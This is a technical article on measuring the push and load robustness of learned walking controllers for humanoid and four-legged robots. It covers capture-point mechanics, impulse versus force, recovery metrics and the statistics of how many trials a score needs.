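# Physical perturbation testing of learned robot controllers: pushes, added mass and recovery

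## Learned controllers, pushes and the mechanics of balance

Physical perturbation testing measures how robust a robot's controller is. An experimenter disturbs the robot on purpose and records whether it recovers. The perturbation may be an outside force, such as a shove to the chest, or a change to the robot itself, such as a weight strapped to its back. The robot recovers if it returns to what its operator had commanded, standing still or walking at a set speed, without falling.

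Many of today's walking robots run on learned controllers, also called policies. These are neural networks, trained mostly in simulation, that map sensor readings to motor commands. Because nobody writes rules for balance into the network, testers have to push the robot to find out how hard a push it will tolerate. The mechanics of a push are simpler, and a page of algebra gives rough estimates of what a robot of a given size should survive. Without those estimates, it is hard to tell an impressive test result from an easy one.

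### How engineers train a walking policy

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network acts, a formula called the reward scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its numerical parameters) so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers do this in simulation because a simulated fall breaks nothing and a computer can simulate many robots at once. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) simulated thousands of robots in parallel on a single graphics card and trained walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes. Their reward has fewer than ten terms. It adds points for matching the commanded speed and turning rate and for staying up, and subtracts them for a tilted torso, extreme joint angles or jerky commands. An attempt ends as soon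 as anything other than a foot touches the ground. None of the terms concerns pushes, so the network learns to recover from them only because it earns no more reward after a fall.

The output of such a network is usually a set of joint angles to aim for, and a simpler motor controller underneath turns those into torque. *GS-Playground* (2026), which describes a robot simulator, gives a typical arrangement for the G1 and for the four-legged Unitree Go2. The network receives the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's angular velocity, the joint positions and velocities, its own previous action, the commanded velocity and a gait phase. For each joint it returns a number a, and the rest is two lines of arithmetic:

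q_target = q_default + k_a·a

τ = k_p(q_target − q) − k_d·q̇

In this equation, q is the actual joint angle, q̇ is its rate of change and τ is the motor torque. The k_p term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the k_d term acts like a damper. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network sets new targets 50 times a second, while the spring-and-damper loop runs 500 times a second. A push lasting a tenth of a second therefore spans about five target updates. The network inputs listed in *GS-Playground* don't include outside force or body mass, so the network has to infer both from how the body moves.

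A simulator never matches the real machine exactly, and engineers call the resulting difference in behaviour the sim-to-real gap. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated robot slightly different physics so that the network cannot rely on any one version. *No More Marching* (2025) describes training on 4,096 simulated copies of the humanoid Digit with randomised body masses, centres of mass, joint stiffness and torque delays. For a G1, *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) lists trunk masses from 2 kg below standard to 5 kg above, and centre-of-mass shifts of up to 10 cm along each axis. Seo and colleagues added pushes every 5 to 10 seconds, and every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder setting. PPO, the field's standard training algorithm, performed poorly in the harder setting, while their own two algorithms handled it. Too much disturbance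 early on can make training fail, so the method in *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) starts with weak upper-body disturbances and strengthens them as the simulated robot learns to walk steadily.

These ranges record only what the network met in training. A range of added trunk mass that stops at 5 kg doesn't show how the robot will behave at 8 kg. It doesn't even show how the robot will behave at 4 kg when a shove arrives from the left in the middle of a stride, since a 20-second attempt with pushes 5 to 10 seconds apart contains only a handful of pushes. The largest safe push can't be read from the network's weights either, because no single weight represents it and whether the robot falls also depends on the motors, the floor and the position of the feet at that moment. In *Grounding the Three-Dimensional Divergent Component of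 Motion*, Schuller, Mesesan and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric method for explaining why a robot reacted to a disturbance as it did, and they name reinforcement learning as a black box that could benefit from one. But their method explains a motion only after it has happened, so someone still has to push the robot first.

### Force, time and impulse

Test reports often give a push in newtons. That is half of the information. What changes a body's motion is the impulse, the force summed over the time it acts:

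J = ∫F dt = mΔv

Impulse is measured in newton-seconds (N·s), and on a free body it equals the momentum the body gains. A force of 300 N for 0.1 s and a force of 60 N for 0.5 s both give an impulse of 30 N·s, and either would change the speed of a free 35 kg body by 0.86 m/s. *Standing push recovery*, a research page, describes a simulated humanoid that stays up under a force of 9,000 N, about the weight of a small car. The force lasts only one millisecond, so its impulse is 9 N·s, about that of a firm shove.

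An experiment on people supports this. In *Center of pressure displacement due to graded controlled perturbations to the trunk*, Paterna, Dvir and colleagues (2022) used a force-controlled pneumatic pusher on the backs of 14 young adults standing on a force plate. They varied the impulse from 2 to 10 N·s with the force fixed at 40 N, then varied the force from 20 to 100 N with the impulse fixed at 5 N·s. How far each person's weight shifted under the feet correlated strongly with impulse, at 0.96 on average. The correlation with force was about 0.48 and was not statistically significant for half of the subjects. All the pushes were small enough that nobody should have needed to take a step, so the result applies to ordinary swaying and does not show how large a push makes people lose their balance.

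### The inverted pendulum and the capture point

To find that point, engineers shrink the robot to a single mass m at a fixed height z, balanced on a weightless leg. This is the linear inverted pendulum. The ground pushes back through one spot under the foot, the centre of pressure p, and the line of that push runs through the mass. If the mass sits at horizontal position x, the sideways part of the push stands to the upward part as x − p stands to z. The upward part just carries the weight, mg. So

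ẍ = ω²(x − p), with ω = √(g/z)

and the mass accelerates away from the centre of pressure, faster the further it has already gone. Position alone does not decide whether the robot falls, because a mass still above the foot may be moving too fast to stop. The quantity that decides it combines position with velocity v:

ξ = x + v/ω

Roboticists call ξ the capture point: the spot where the simplified robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. Hof, Gazendam and Sinke (2005), in *The condition for dynamic stability*, derived the same quantity for standing people under the name "extrapolated centre of mass". Differentiating it and putting in the pendulum equation gives ξ̇ = ω(ξ − p), whose solution for a fixed p is

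ξ(T) = p + (ξ₀ − p)e^(ωT)

The gap between the capture point and the centre of pressure grows exponentially. For a small humanoid with z = 0.7 m, ω is about 3.7 per second, so the gap doubles roughly every 0.19 s.

Everything now hangs on where the robot can put p. By tensing its ankles it can move the centre of pressure anywhere under the foot, but not past the edge. While the capture point lies over the foot, the robot can place p beyond it and drive it back. Once the capture point has passed the edge, p can no longer get in front of it, and ankle torque alone cannot save the robot. A sudden push raises the velocity by J/m and so moves the capture point by J/(mω). Set that equal to d, the distance from the resting position to the edge of the foot, and the largest sudden push the robot can take without stepping is

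J = mωd

With m = 35 kg, z = 0.7 m and d = 0.10 m, this comes to 35 × 3.74 × 0.10, or about 13 N·s, which produces a jump in speed of 0.37 m/s.

Real bodies give similar values. Hof and colleagues measured the margin d in ten adults and found averages of 64 mm on two feet and 15.5 mm on one. For the adults' average body mass and leg length, the formula converts these margins to roughly 14 N·s and a little over 3 N·s. In *Dynamic Balancing of Humanoid Robot Walker3 with Proprioceptive Actuation* (2021), a 5 kg ball struck a standing humanoid, which ran a hand-designed controller, with forward impulses of 8 to 12 N·s. At 12 N·s its foot began to tip, by up to 1.5 degrees. But the limit depends heavily on size. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (Shafiee-Ashtiani, Yousefi-Koma and colleagues, 2016) lists the humanoid SURENA III at 98 kg, with a centre of mass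 75 cm high and feet 25 cm long. If its weight rests over mid-foot, the formula gives a limit of 44 N·s. Dividing an impulse by mω converts it to a distance on the floor, which makes large and small robots easier to compare. *Benchmarking Standing Stability for Bipedal Robots* (Castano, Espuela and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pendulum model to put standing-stability scores for robots of different sizes on a common scale.

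The formula assumes an instant reaction. If the centre of pressure does not move for the first 50 ms after the push, the capture point's distance from it grows by a fifth, and the 13 N·s limit drops to about 11. The formula also leaves out the upper body. Walker3 rotated its trunk, as people do when a push is too strong for the ankles. Swinging the trunk or arms lets the body push sideways on the ground harder than the pendulum model allows, until the joints reach their limits.

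Then there is stepping. Suppose the push has thrown the capture point to ξ₀, past the edge of the foot. The robot moves its centre of pressure to the edge at once, which slows the runaway as much as possible, and swings its other foot forward. If that foot lands after time T, a distance s ahead, the edge of the support moves from d to d + s. The robot can still stop if the capture point has not passed the new edge by then, that is, if d + (ξ₀ − d)e^(ωT) ≤ d + s. Solving for the push gives

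J = mω(d + s·e^(−ωT))

A 40 cm step that lands after 0.3 s raises the example robot's limit from 13 to 30 N·s, but the same step landing after 0.5 s raises it only to 21 N·s. Stepping quickly matters as much as stepping far, and simulations of a more complete robot support this. In *Walking Control Based on Step Timing Adaptation* (2017), a humanoid with a controller that was not learned withstood sideways pushes of up to 20 N·s (200 N for 0.1 s) when its step duration was fixed, and up to 117 N·s when the controller could also choose the timing of each step.

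None of these numbers is a strict upper limit. *Stability Region Based Analysis of Walking and Push Recovery Control* (2021) compared a whole-body model with its pendulum equivalent and found that the whole body could recover by stepping from considerably more states than the pendulum's one-step limit allows. The pendulum can also overestimate recovery, mostly because of how it treats contact with the floor. Its foot never slips, whereas Schuller and colleagues list three ways a real contact can fail (tilting, sliding and twisting) and criticise earlier push-recovery methods for neglecting friction.

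The largest push a walking robot can absorb depends on the push's direction and when in the stride it comes. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) maps the largest jump in velocity that a humanoid could absorb while standing on its right leg, for twelve directions and four moments of the stride. The robot coped better with pushes to the left near the beginning and end of the stride, and with pushes to the right near when the feet change over. Much of this asymmetry arose because the swinging leg can cross only so far in front of the standing leg. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* that capture-point tools were developed around two-legged robots. These tools do not carry over directly to four-legged robots, which have point-like feet and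 several legs in the air at once.

### Why a long push moves a robot less

Impulse is a better measure than force, but it is not the whole story either. An outside force F at the height of the centre of mass adds one term to the capture-point equation, as Shafiee-Ashtiani and colleagues write it:

ξ̇ = ω(ξ − p) + F/(mω)

Start at rest with ξ = 0 and, to keep things simple, hold p at 0. A constant force that lasts for time T leaves the capture point at F(e^(ωT) − 1)/(mω²). A sudden blow with the same impulse, J = FT, puts it at J/(mω) straight away, and by time T that has grown to J·e^(ωT)/(mω). The displacement from the long push, as a fraction of the displacement from the blow, is

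(1 − e^(−ωT))/(ωT)

which is always below one and shrinks as T grows. The blow delivers all its momentum at the start, so all of it has the full time T to grow exponentially. Most of the long push arrives later and has less time.

The same factor changes the no-step limit. If the robot moves its centre of pressure to the edge of the foot the moment the push begins, it can take an impulse of mωd divided by that fraction. For the 35 kg example:

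| Duration of push | Displacement relative to a sudden blow | Largest impulse without a step | Corresponding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 1.00 | 13 N·s | not defined |
| 0.1 s | 0.83 | 16 N·s | 157 N |
| 0.5 s | 0.45 | 29 N·s | 58 N |
| 1.0 s | 0.26 | 50 N·s | 50 N |

So the two earlier pushes of 30 N·s are not equivalent. The push of 300 N for 0.1 s is nearly twice what the robot can withstand while standing, and the push of 60 N for 0.5 s is only just too much. The last column levels off at mgd/z, which is 49 N here. The robot can lean against any smaller force for as long as its motors hold out, so the impulse can reach hundreds of newton-seconds without a fall. A usable test report therefore needs two of the three quantities (force, duration and impulse) or, better, the whole force curve.

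Paterna and colleagues saw some of this effect in people. Per newton-second of impulse, their short 100 N pushes shifted the subjects' weight more than their 20 N and 40 N pushes did. The difference was modest, as expected, since even the longest of these equal-impulse pushes lasted only about a quarter of a second.

### What added mass changes

Strapping a weight to a robot is mechanically more complicated than pushing it, because the weight changes several terms of the model at once and some of those changes have opposing effects.

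Fixing 5 kg to the 35 kg robot at a height of 0.9 m, directly above its old centre of mass, brings the total to 40 kg, raises z to 0.725 m and lowers ω slightly, to 3.68. The no-step limit mωd rises from 13.1 to 14.7 N·s. An impulse of 10 N·s changes the loaded robot's speed by 0.25 m/s, compared with 0.29 m/s without the load. Many simulated tests apply a push as a sudden jump in velocity. A jump of 0.3 m/s corresponds to an impulse of 10.5 N·s on the bare robot and 12 N·s on the loaded one, so a tester who keeps the jump constant while adding weight also increases the impulse.

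If the same 5 kg is mounted 20 cm in front of the body, the combined centre of mass shifts forward by 5 × 0.20 / 40 = 0.025 m. Unless the robot leans back to compensate, its forward margin shrinks from 10 cm to 7.5 cm, and the limit for a push from behind drops to 11 N·s. If the heel margin was also 10 cm, it grows to 12.5 cm, and the limit for a push from the front rises to 18 N·s. A test that pushes only from the front would therefore record an improvement, even though the robot now tolerates less of a push from behind.

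Holding the centre of pressure at the edge of the foot takes an ankle torque of about mgd, which is 34 N·m for the bare robot and 39 N·m with the load. The gain from a well-centred load therefore depends on spare ankle torque. If the ankles can supply only 34 N·m, the loaded robot can't use the outer part of its foot, and the limit falls back to 12.9 N·s even when the load is well centred. Extra weight also makes the joints sag, because in the spring-and-damper loop a joint at rest produces torque only in proportion to the gap between its target and actual angles. A 5 kg load held 30 cm in front of the shoulder needs almost 15 N·m, so with a k_p of 100 N·m per radian the arm hangs more than 8 degrees below its target. A learned controller can correct for this by aiming higher, since it receives the joint angles, but whether it does depends on the conditions it was trained on.

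Added mass also increases rotational inertia, a body's resistance to being turned, by an amount that grows with the square of the mass's distance from the axis. Five kilograms add 0.2 kg·m² at 20 cm from the axis and 1.25 kg·m² at 50 cm, on outstretched arms. A trunk with more inertia turns more slowly under the same torque. This is partly useful, because the trunk takes longer to reach its joint limit and the robot can push against it for longer. Extra inertia on a leg is bad because the leg swings more slowly and the recovery step lands later. Through the e^(−ωT) term in the stepping formula, this delay reduces the size of push the robot can recover from.

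All of this holds for a fixed load, one that moves rigidly with the body. A fixed load changes the constants of the problem, and a controller that has adjusted to them needs no further adjustment. A swinging load, such as a bucket on a rope or a half-full tank, also moves on its own. When someone shoves a robot with a bucket hanging from its hand, the bucket at first stays behind, so its mass does little to resist the shove, and it pulls on the robot a moment later. A 5 kg bucket that swings out to 20 degrees pulls sideways with about 16 N, alternating in direction with a period of about 1.1 s on a 30 cm rope. A humanoid taking two steps a second sways from side to side once every second, which is close enough for the two motions to reinforce each other. The inputs listed in *GS-Playground* don't include the bucket's angle, so a controller limited to them can only react to the pulls as they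 come.

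## How recovery is scored and how many trials a score needs

The pendulum formulas roughly predict a robot's limit. To measure it, a tester pushes the robot many times and turns the outcomes into a score. The score depends on what the tester counts as a recovery and which pushes the average includes. With only ten or twenty pushes, it also depends heavily on luck.

### What counts as a recovery

The simplest score is the success rate k/n, where k of n trials end in recovery, but papers define recovery differently. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training the simulated G1, counts a trial as a success unless the torso touches anything, the base drops below 0.30 m or the trunk tilts past about 53°. *RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026), which also simulates the G1, requires the trunk to stay within 45° of vertical and the robot to return to stable standing within 10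 s. A robot that leans to 50° and then recovers would therefore count as a success in *ADP* but a failure in *RecoverFormer*.

The length of the trial also affects what counts as recovery. Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025), in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, pushed a simulated four-legged robot at a random moment between 2.5 and 3.5 s into a 5 s walk. They counted it as recovered if it was still walking at the end, 1.5 to 2.5 s after the push. Recovery can take longer. In simulations by Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids*, the humanoid Valkyrie took eight steps after a push of 240 N·s and came to rest after about 3 s.

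In hardware tests, there may be no fall to observe. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, hung the humanoid Digit loosely from an overhead rail so that it could not hit the floor. They used the operator's observation and the recorded motion to decide whether it would have fallen.

Some outcomes fall between success and failure, such as when a robot takes a step but stays upright. *Hold Before You Step* (2026) compares a humanoid controller built to stay in place with one that steps, over 80 paired runs with pushes of 50 to 80 N. The usual score, the number of recoveries, is almost the same for both, at 65 against 62. But the controller built to stay in place held its position in 30 runs and the stepping one in none, a difference that matters more for a robot working next to a ledge. The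 paper registered its pass criteria before the comparison (at most four fewer recoveries and at most 80% of the steps), so the score could not be chosen after the results were in.

Drift is a similar problem. A robot that staggers two metres and then stands still has not fallen, but it has left the place where its operator wanted it. Liu's training reward treats a hand on a wall as useful when the wall pushes back against the fall. Using the wall is sensible, but the score then depends on the room as well as the robot, so it is a poor guide to how the same robot would do in an open hall. It would be safest to report the share of trials in each category (held, stepped, used a support, fell) and let readers decide which outcomes count as recovery.

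A success rate also depends on the mix of pushes it covers, which the rate alone doesn't show. Spoljaric and colleagues report rates for all pushes below 100 N, below 150 N and so on up to 300 N, so every figure includes the gentler pushes. The controller they chose for further study scores 92.3% below 250 N and 85.7% below 300 N. If the forces were spread evenly from 50 to 300 N, its success rate between 250 and 300 N was only about 59%.

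### The largest push a robot survives

The recoverable impulse avoids that mixture by giving the edge of the safe range:

J_q = the largest J at which the success rate stays above q

For their version, J80, Lee and colleagues model a push as a sudden jump Δv in the body's velocity. They raise Δv from 1.5 to 4.5 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s and average the success rate over four directions. J80 is the largest mΔv at which this average is above 80%. Their reported impulses imply a mass m of 33 kg, so each step is 16.5 N·s. ADP scores 115.5 N·s and AMP, an older method that rewards natural-looking motion, scores 99 N·s. This gap is one step, the smallest difference the test can detect, so the true limits could be almost equal or almost 33 N·s apart.

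AMP's score also seems inconsistent with the definition, because the same paper reports a 73.4% success rate for AMP at 99 N·s. The paper's success rates all match multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 trials. With that many trials, 73.4% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so a separate run of the sweep might have given a rate just above 80%.

Averaging survival rates over push directions can hide a weakness in one direction. A robot that survives every push from three directions but only a quarter of those from the fourth averages 81% and passes.

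A polar map shows how the largest push a controller can recover from varies with direction. Spoljaric and colleagues applied pushes of random force and direction, then fitted a classifier to find the boundary between recoveries and falls. All their controllers tolerated more force along the line of walking than from the side. Such a map needs many pushes near the boundary in every direction. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports over 300 pushes on the small biped Bolt, divided into 45° sectors. The robot appeared to withstand more force in one diagonal sector than in the other diagonal sectors, which the paper attributes to too few pushes there.

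A well-filled map can still mislead if every push comes at the same point in the stride. *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports that a walking humanoid with a model-based controller withstood 175 N from left to right but only 80 N from right to left, and attributes the difference to which leg was carrying the weight when the push began. If the pushes had come half a stride later, the robot would presumably have been weaker against those from left to right.

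### Recovery time, peak tilt and velocity error

Recovery time runs from the push until the robot's errors drop below set thresholds. Suppose a velocity error of 3 m/s decays exponentially with a time constant of 0.5 s. It passes 0.2 m/s after 1.35 s and 0.1 m/s after 1.7 s, so halving the threshold lengthens the recovery time by about a quarter. The score also depends on which errors are measured. Lee and colleagues show a sideways push after which the AMP policy regained its speed while its trunk went on swaying by 10 to 15° for almost 2 s. They set thresholds on both velocity and attitude, so their recovery time includes the swaying. When a robot sways, its error can also drop below a threshold and rise above it again, so the definition should specify how long the error has to stay below.

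A fall has no recovery time, so Lee and colleagues give it a fixed penalty, which combines fall rate and recovery speed in one score. ADP's average recovery time is 2.48 s against 4.76 s for AMP, a reduction of 48%, but AMP also fell more often. The paper's weakest policy fell in 94.5% of trials and averaged 10.52 s, so the penalty must have been roughly 11 s per fall. Without the falls, the averages are about 1.7 s for ADP and 2.5 s for AMP, a reduction of about a third. Averaging only the trials without falls has the opposite flaw, because a controller that falls after every hard push is scored only on its quick, easy recoveries. The fall rate and the average recovery time without falls therefore belong together in the results.

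Peak tilt is the largest angle between the trunk and the vertical during a trial. In Liu's example runs, it was 7° after a 100 N push and 20° after a 250 N push. Tilt therefore grew faster than force, increasing about 2.9 times for 2.5 times the force, although Liu describes the growth as slower than proportional. Peak tilt also doesn't always show how close a robot came to falling. A robot that swings its trunk to keep its balance tilts a long way, and a stiff robot may barely tilt at one push but fall at a slightly larger one.

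Velocity error after the push is usually a root-mean-square value over a window of length T:

e = √( (1/T) ∫ |v − v_cmd|² dt )

A longer measurement window lowers the root-mean-square velocity error, e, for the same motion. If a 3 m/s error decays with a time constant of 0.3 s, e is 0.82 m/s over 2 s and 0.52 m/s over 5 s. In both cases the robot ends up 0.9 m off course, and the score includes no penalty for staying there.

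### Comparing robots of different sizes

An impulse of 30 N·s disturbs a child-sized robot much more than a 137 kg Valkyrie. Dividing the impulse J by the robot's mass m gives J/m, the change in speed the push would cause. Dividing by weight instead gives J/(mg), which is measured in seconds but carries the same information. The Bolt paper uses this form, and its example of 4% of body weight for one second corresponds to a change of 0.39 m/s. The push-recovery contest at RoboCup, a robot football tournament, also accounts for the robot's mass. A swinging pendulum delivers the push, and the score depends on how far back the pendulum starts and on the ratio of its mass to the robot's, according to *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024).

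Dividing a push by the robot's mass doesn't account for the robot's height. Yang and colleagues tabulate pushes from several studies, including 29.9 N·s on the 53 kg HRP3L-JSK and 72 N·s on Valkyrie. HRP3L-JSK took the larger push per kilogram, 0.56 against 0.53 N·s/kg. But Valkyrie's centre of mass is higher (1.1 m against 0.8 m), so it topples more slowly, and the same change in speed moves its capture point further. Dividing by mω instead reverses the order, giving shifts of 16 cm for HRP3L-JSK and 18 cm for Valkyrie. Neither measure accounts for the differences in testing: HRP3L-JSK was a real robot that took steps, while Valkyrie was simulated and did not step on this push.

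In 2024, Castano and colleagues proposed a measure, published in *IEEE Access* in 2025, based on the largest angular momentum a standing biped can have before it falls, normalised with the pendulum model and the capture point. They tried their procedure on two simulated humanoids, COMAN and WALK-MAN, and on the H3 exoskeleton. In the pendulum model, a sudden push J at the height z of the centre of mass produces an angular momentum of Jz about the foot. The no-step limit mωd then becomes m·d·√(gz), or 9.2 N·m·s for the 35 kg robot of the earlier examples. Dividing a measured limit by this value would give a pure number, with 1 meaning that the robot does as well as a pendulum that uses only its ankles. Normalising makes controllers easier to compare because it removes the advantage of a heavy body or long feet. Someone deciding whether a robot can work in a crowded corridor needs the plain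 figure in newton-seconds, which includes that advantage.

### What a given number of trials can show

Suppose a robot survives all of its n pushes. Its true failure rate p could still be well above zero, because a run without falls has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

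| Pushes without a fall | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a slightly more cautious figure for 20 successes out of 20, a success rate of at least 83.2%. The figure is lower because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

A measured success rate is most uncertain when it is near 50%. Measuring such a rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 real trials, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot-hand research. At that precision, a polar map with eight directions and five push sizes would need 4,000 pushes. A simulator can run these easily, but few laboratories would run that many on a real humanoid.

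These intervals account only for chance variation among independent trials under fixed conditions. Liu reports the success rate for a 150 N push under standard conditions twice, as 85.0% in one table and 93.5% in another, each from 200 episodes. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the two set-ups probably differed in some way. *Physical AI* warns that real trials can also be correlated when they share a set-up or an operator, or when the robot runs continuously.

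A thousand pushes on one trained network measure that network very well but provide little information about the method that produced it. Yang and colleagues trained Valkyrie with three algorithms and found forward-push limits of 240, 192 and 75 N·s, differences that they attribute partly to randomness in training. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about objects, arguing that a claim that a robot hand can handle new objects depends on the number of objects tested rather than the number of attempts.

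### Estimating a threshold

A staircase procedure concentrates trials on intermediate push sizes, whereas testing every size 100 times wastes most of them on pushes that are plainly too weak or too strong. The tester raises the push one step after each recovery and lowers it one step after each fall, so the size settles around the level where half the trials succeed. To aim near 80%, the tester raises the push only after three recoveries in a row and still lowers it after each fall. The size then settles around the level where three straight recoveries have a probability of one half (p³ = ½), or a success rate p of 79%.

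The alternative is to push at a range of sizes and fit an S-shaped logistic curve to all the outcomes:

P(J) = 1 / (1 + e^((J − J₅₀)/s))

Here J₅₀ is the impulse that the robot survives half the time, and s describes how gradually the survival rate falls as the impulse increases. The 80% limit is J₅₀ − 1.39s, or about 24.5 N·s when J₅₀ = 30 N·s and s = 4 N·s. Unlike J80 on a grid, the fitted limit can fall between two tested impulses, and it comes with a confidence interval.

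The recovery rate falls gradually as pushes get larger, partly because the push a robot can survive depends on when in the stride it lands. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* describes 100 simulated diagonal pushes at each of three sizes, spread evenly over the stride. The robot reliably survived the smallest pushes, and failures under the larger ones clustered at moments when its body was already moving fast in the direction of the push. If a robot's limit varied evenly between 20 and 40 N·s over a stride, pushes at random moments would give an 80% limit of 24 N·s, while a tester who always pushed at the best moment would report 40 N·s.

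Weng and colleagues deliberately left the phase uncontrolled but recorded it for each blow. They argued that phase is part of the robot's own variability and that fixing it would be unfair. Its effect would average out over hundreds of blows, but they had only 36, divided among three controllers. One controller recovered from a blow at 3.214 m/s and fell after one at 3.216 m/s.

The stopping rule also biases the score. Weng and colleagues raised the air pressure behind their impactor step by step and, to protect the robot, stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. The three controllers ended up with 9, 13 and 14 trials. A controller that survives 70% of blows has about a 50% chance of falling twice in a row in its first ten, so bad luck can end its series before it reaches blows it might have survived. The raw success rates aren't comparable either, because a series that stops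 early ends in two falls, which lowers its rate, but also skips the hardest blows, which raises it. A tester who needs such a rule can reduce the bias by fitting a curve to the results of the individual blows.

### Two controllers, ten pushes each

Suppose controller A recovers from nine pushes out of ten and controller B from six out of ten, with all pushes the same size. The exact 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate runs from 55% to nearly 100% for A and from 26% to 88% for B. The difference is not statistically significant, because by Fisher's exact test two equally good controllers would differ by at least this much 30% of the time. With ten pushes each, even a controller that recovers every time is significantly better at the usual 5% level only if the other recovers five times or fewer.

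If two controllers have true recovery rates of 90% and 60%, a tester needs about 32 pushes per controller for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 70% and 60%, *Physical AI* gives a figure of 356 pushes per controller.

Matching the trials can help. If both controllers face the same ten pushes at the same points in the stride, as a simulator allows, McNemar's test uses only the pushes where their outcomes differ. In the example there might be three, with A recovering each time and B failing. A split that one-sided still happens by chance a quarter of the time, and significance would require six out of six. By the same arithmetic, the 65 recoveries against 62 in *Hold Before You Step* cannot be a significant difference, however the pairs fell, but the difference between 30 runs held in place and none is overwhelming.

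Adding ten more pushes and testing again makes a false alarm more likely than the stated error rate, because each look at the data is another chance for one. Checking at the 5% level after each of two equal batches raises the overall rate to about 8%, and after each of five batches to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that permits a look after every trial, provided the tester fixes the error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. On a towel-folding task where two policies succeeded 56% and 92% of the time, the test needed about 20 trials per policy instead of the planned 50. When one policy scored 59% and 68% in two different settings, the test had not reached a decision after 100 trials in each, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that a reliable answer would take about 500. A tester who stops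 early and also wants to report a success rate needs a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid whenever the trials stop.

Graded scores can save more trials. The method in *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running measure of the evidence that policy A is better than policy B. The measure starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the tester multiplies it by 1 + b(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the policies' scores and b is a weight chosen before the pair is run. All three values lie between 0 and 1. If the measure reaches 20, the tester may declare A better with at most a 5% risk of error. With pass/fail scores and b fixed at 0.5, three pushes that A passes and B fails raise it to only 3.4. On manipulation tasks, the paper's tests with partial credit needed about 45% fewer hardware trials than a fixed plan of 50 per policy.

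A push test could use recovery time or peak tilt in the same way, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This might save fewer trials than it does in manipulation, where partial success is more common. A controller can also score better on average smoothness and still fall more often, so a tester who mainly cares about falls has to count them.

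## Pushes by hand on real robots

Few hardware tests include nearly as many trials as these calculations require. Usually someone shoves the robot, and the published result is a video or, at best, a count. Weng and colleagues list the usual methods as pushing by hand, kicking, dragging with a rope, poking with a stick and hitting with a ball. They complain that researchers have used these for decades with hardly any standardisation. The complaint is fair, but a hand push can still give a usable measurement if the tester puts a force sensor between the hand and the robot.

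### The first learned walkers

Early landmark tests used ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) steered it with random joystick commands while someone pushed its body several times. The video shows about 40 seconds of this. They describe the test as qualitative and don't report the number or strength of the pushes. They also report five minutes of operation without a failure, but don't say whether anyone pushed the robot during that time. They did measure how closely the robot followed velocity commands. Over 30 seconds of random commands, its average velocity error was 0.143 m/s, compared with 0.231 m/s for the best existing controller.

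The same paper does give a count for a related skill, getting up after a fall. Hwangbo and colleagues placed the robot in nine random poses, one nearly upside down, and it righted itself every time. By the formula for runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 28%.

The next two major ANYmal papers in *Science Robotics* focused on terrain instead of pushes, and neither describes a push test on the real robot in its main text. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) tested the robot on steps, a wet whiteboard, mud, snow and undergrowth. Its controller also drove two robots through four 60-minute missions in an underground robotics contest without a failure. The only measured push was a simulated sideways force of 50 N for 5 s.

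With that controller, a standing ANYmal starts stepping only if its body moves faster than 0.3 m/s. The robot weighs about 44 kg, so a sudden push needs an impulse of roughly 13 N·s to trigger the steps. A test that used only gentler pushes would miss the stepping response.

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added cameras and laser scanners to ANYmal and took it on a 2.2 km mountain hike, which it finished in 78 minutes without falling. They applied random outside forces only during simulated training. They mention pushing a real robot by hand only once, to free it from obstacles where the older controller had got stuck. A hike like this is good evidence about falls on similar paths. Slips and tree roots also disturb the robot, but by an unknown amount, so the result doesn't show what happens when a person bumps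 into it.

Push tests reappeared in research on humanoid robots. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tested Digit, which is 1.6 m tall and weighs 45 kg. While it walked, they threw a large yoga ball at it, pushed it with a wooden stick and pulled it from behind. They report that it kept its balance in each scenario, but they don't give the forces or the number of attempts. They also compared their controller with the manufacturer's in simulation, with ten runs per terrain and confidence intervals, but tested only slopes, steps and loose planks, not pushes.

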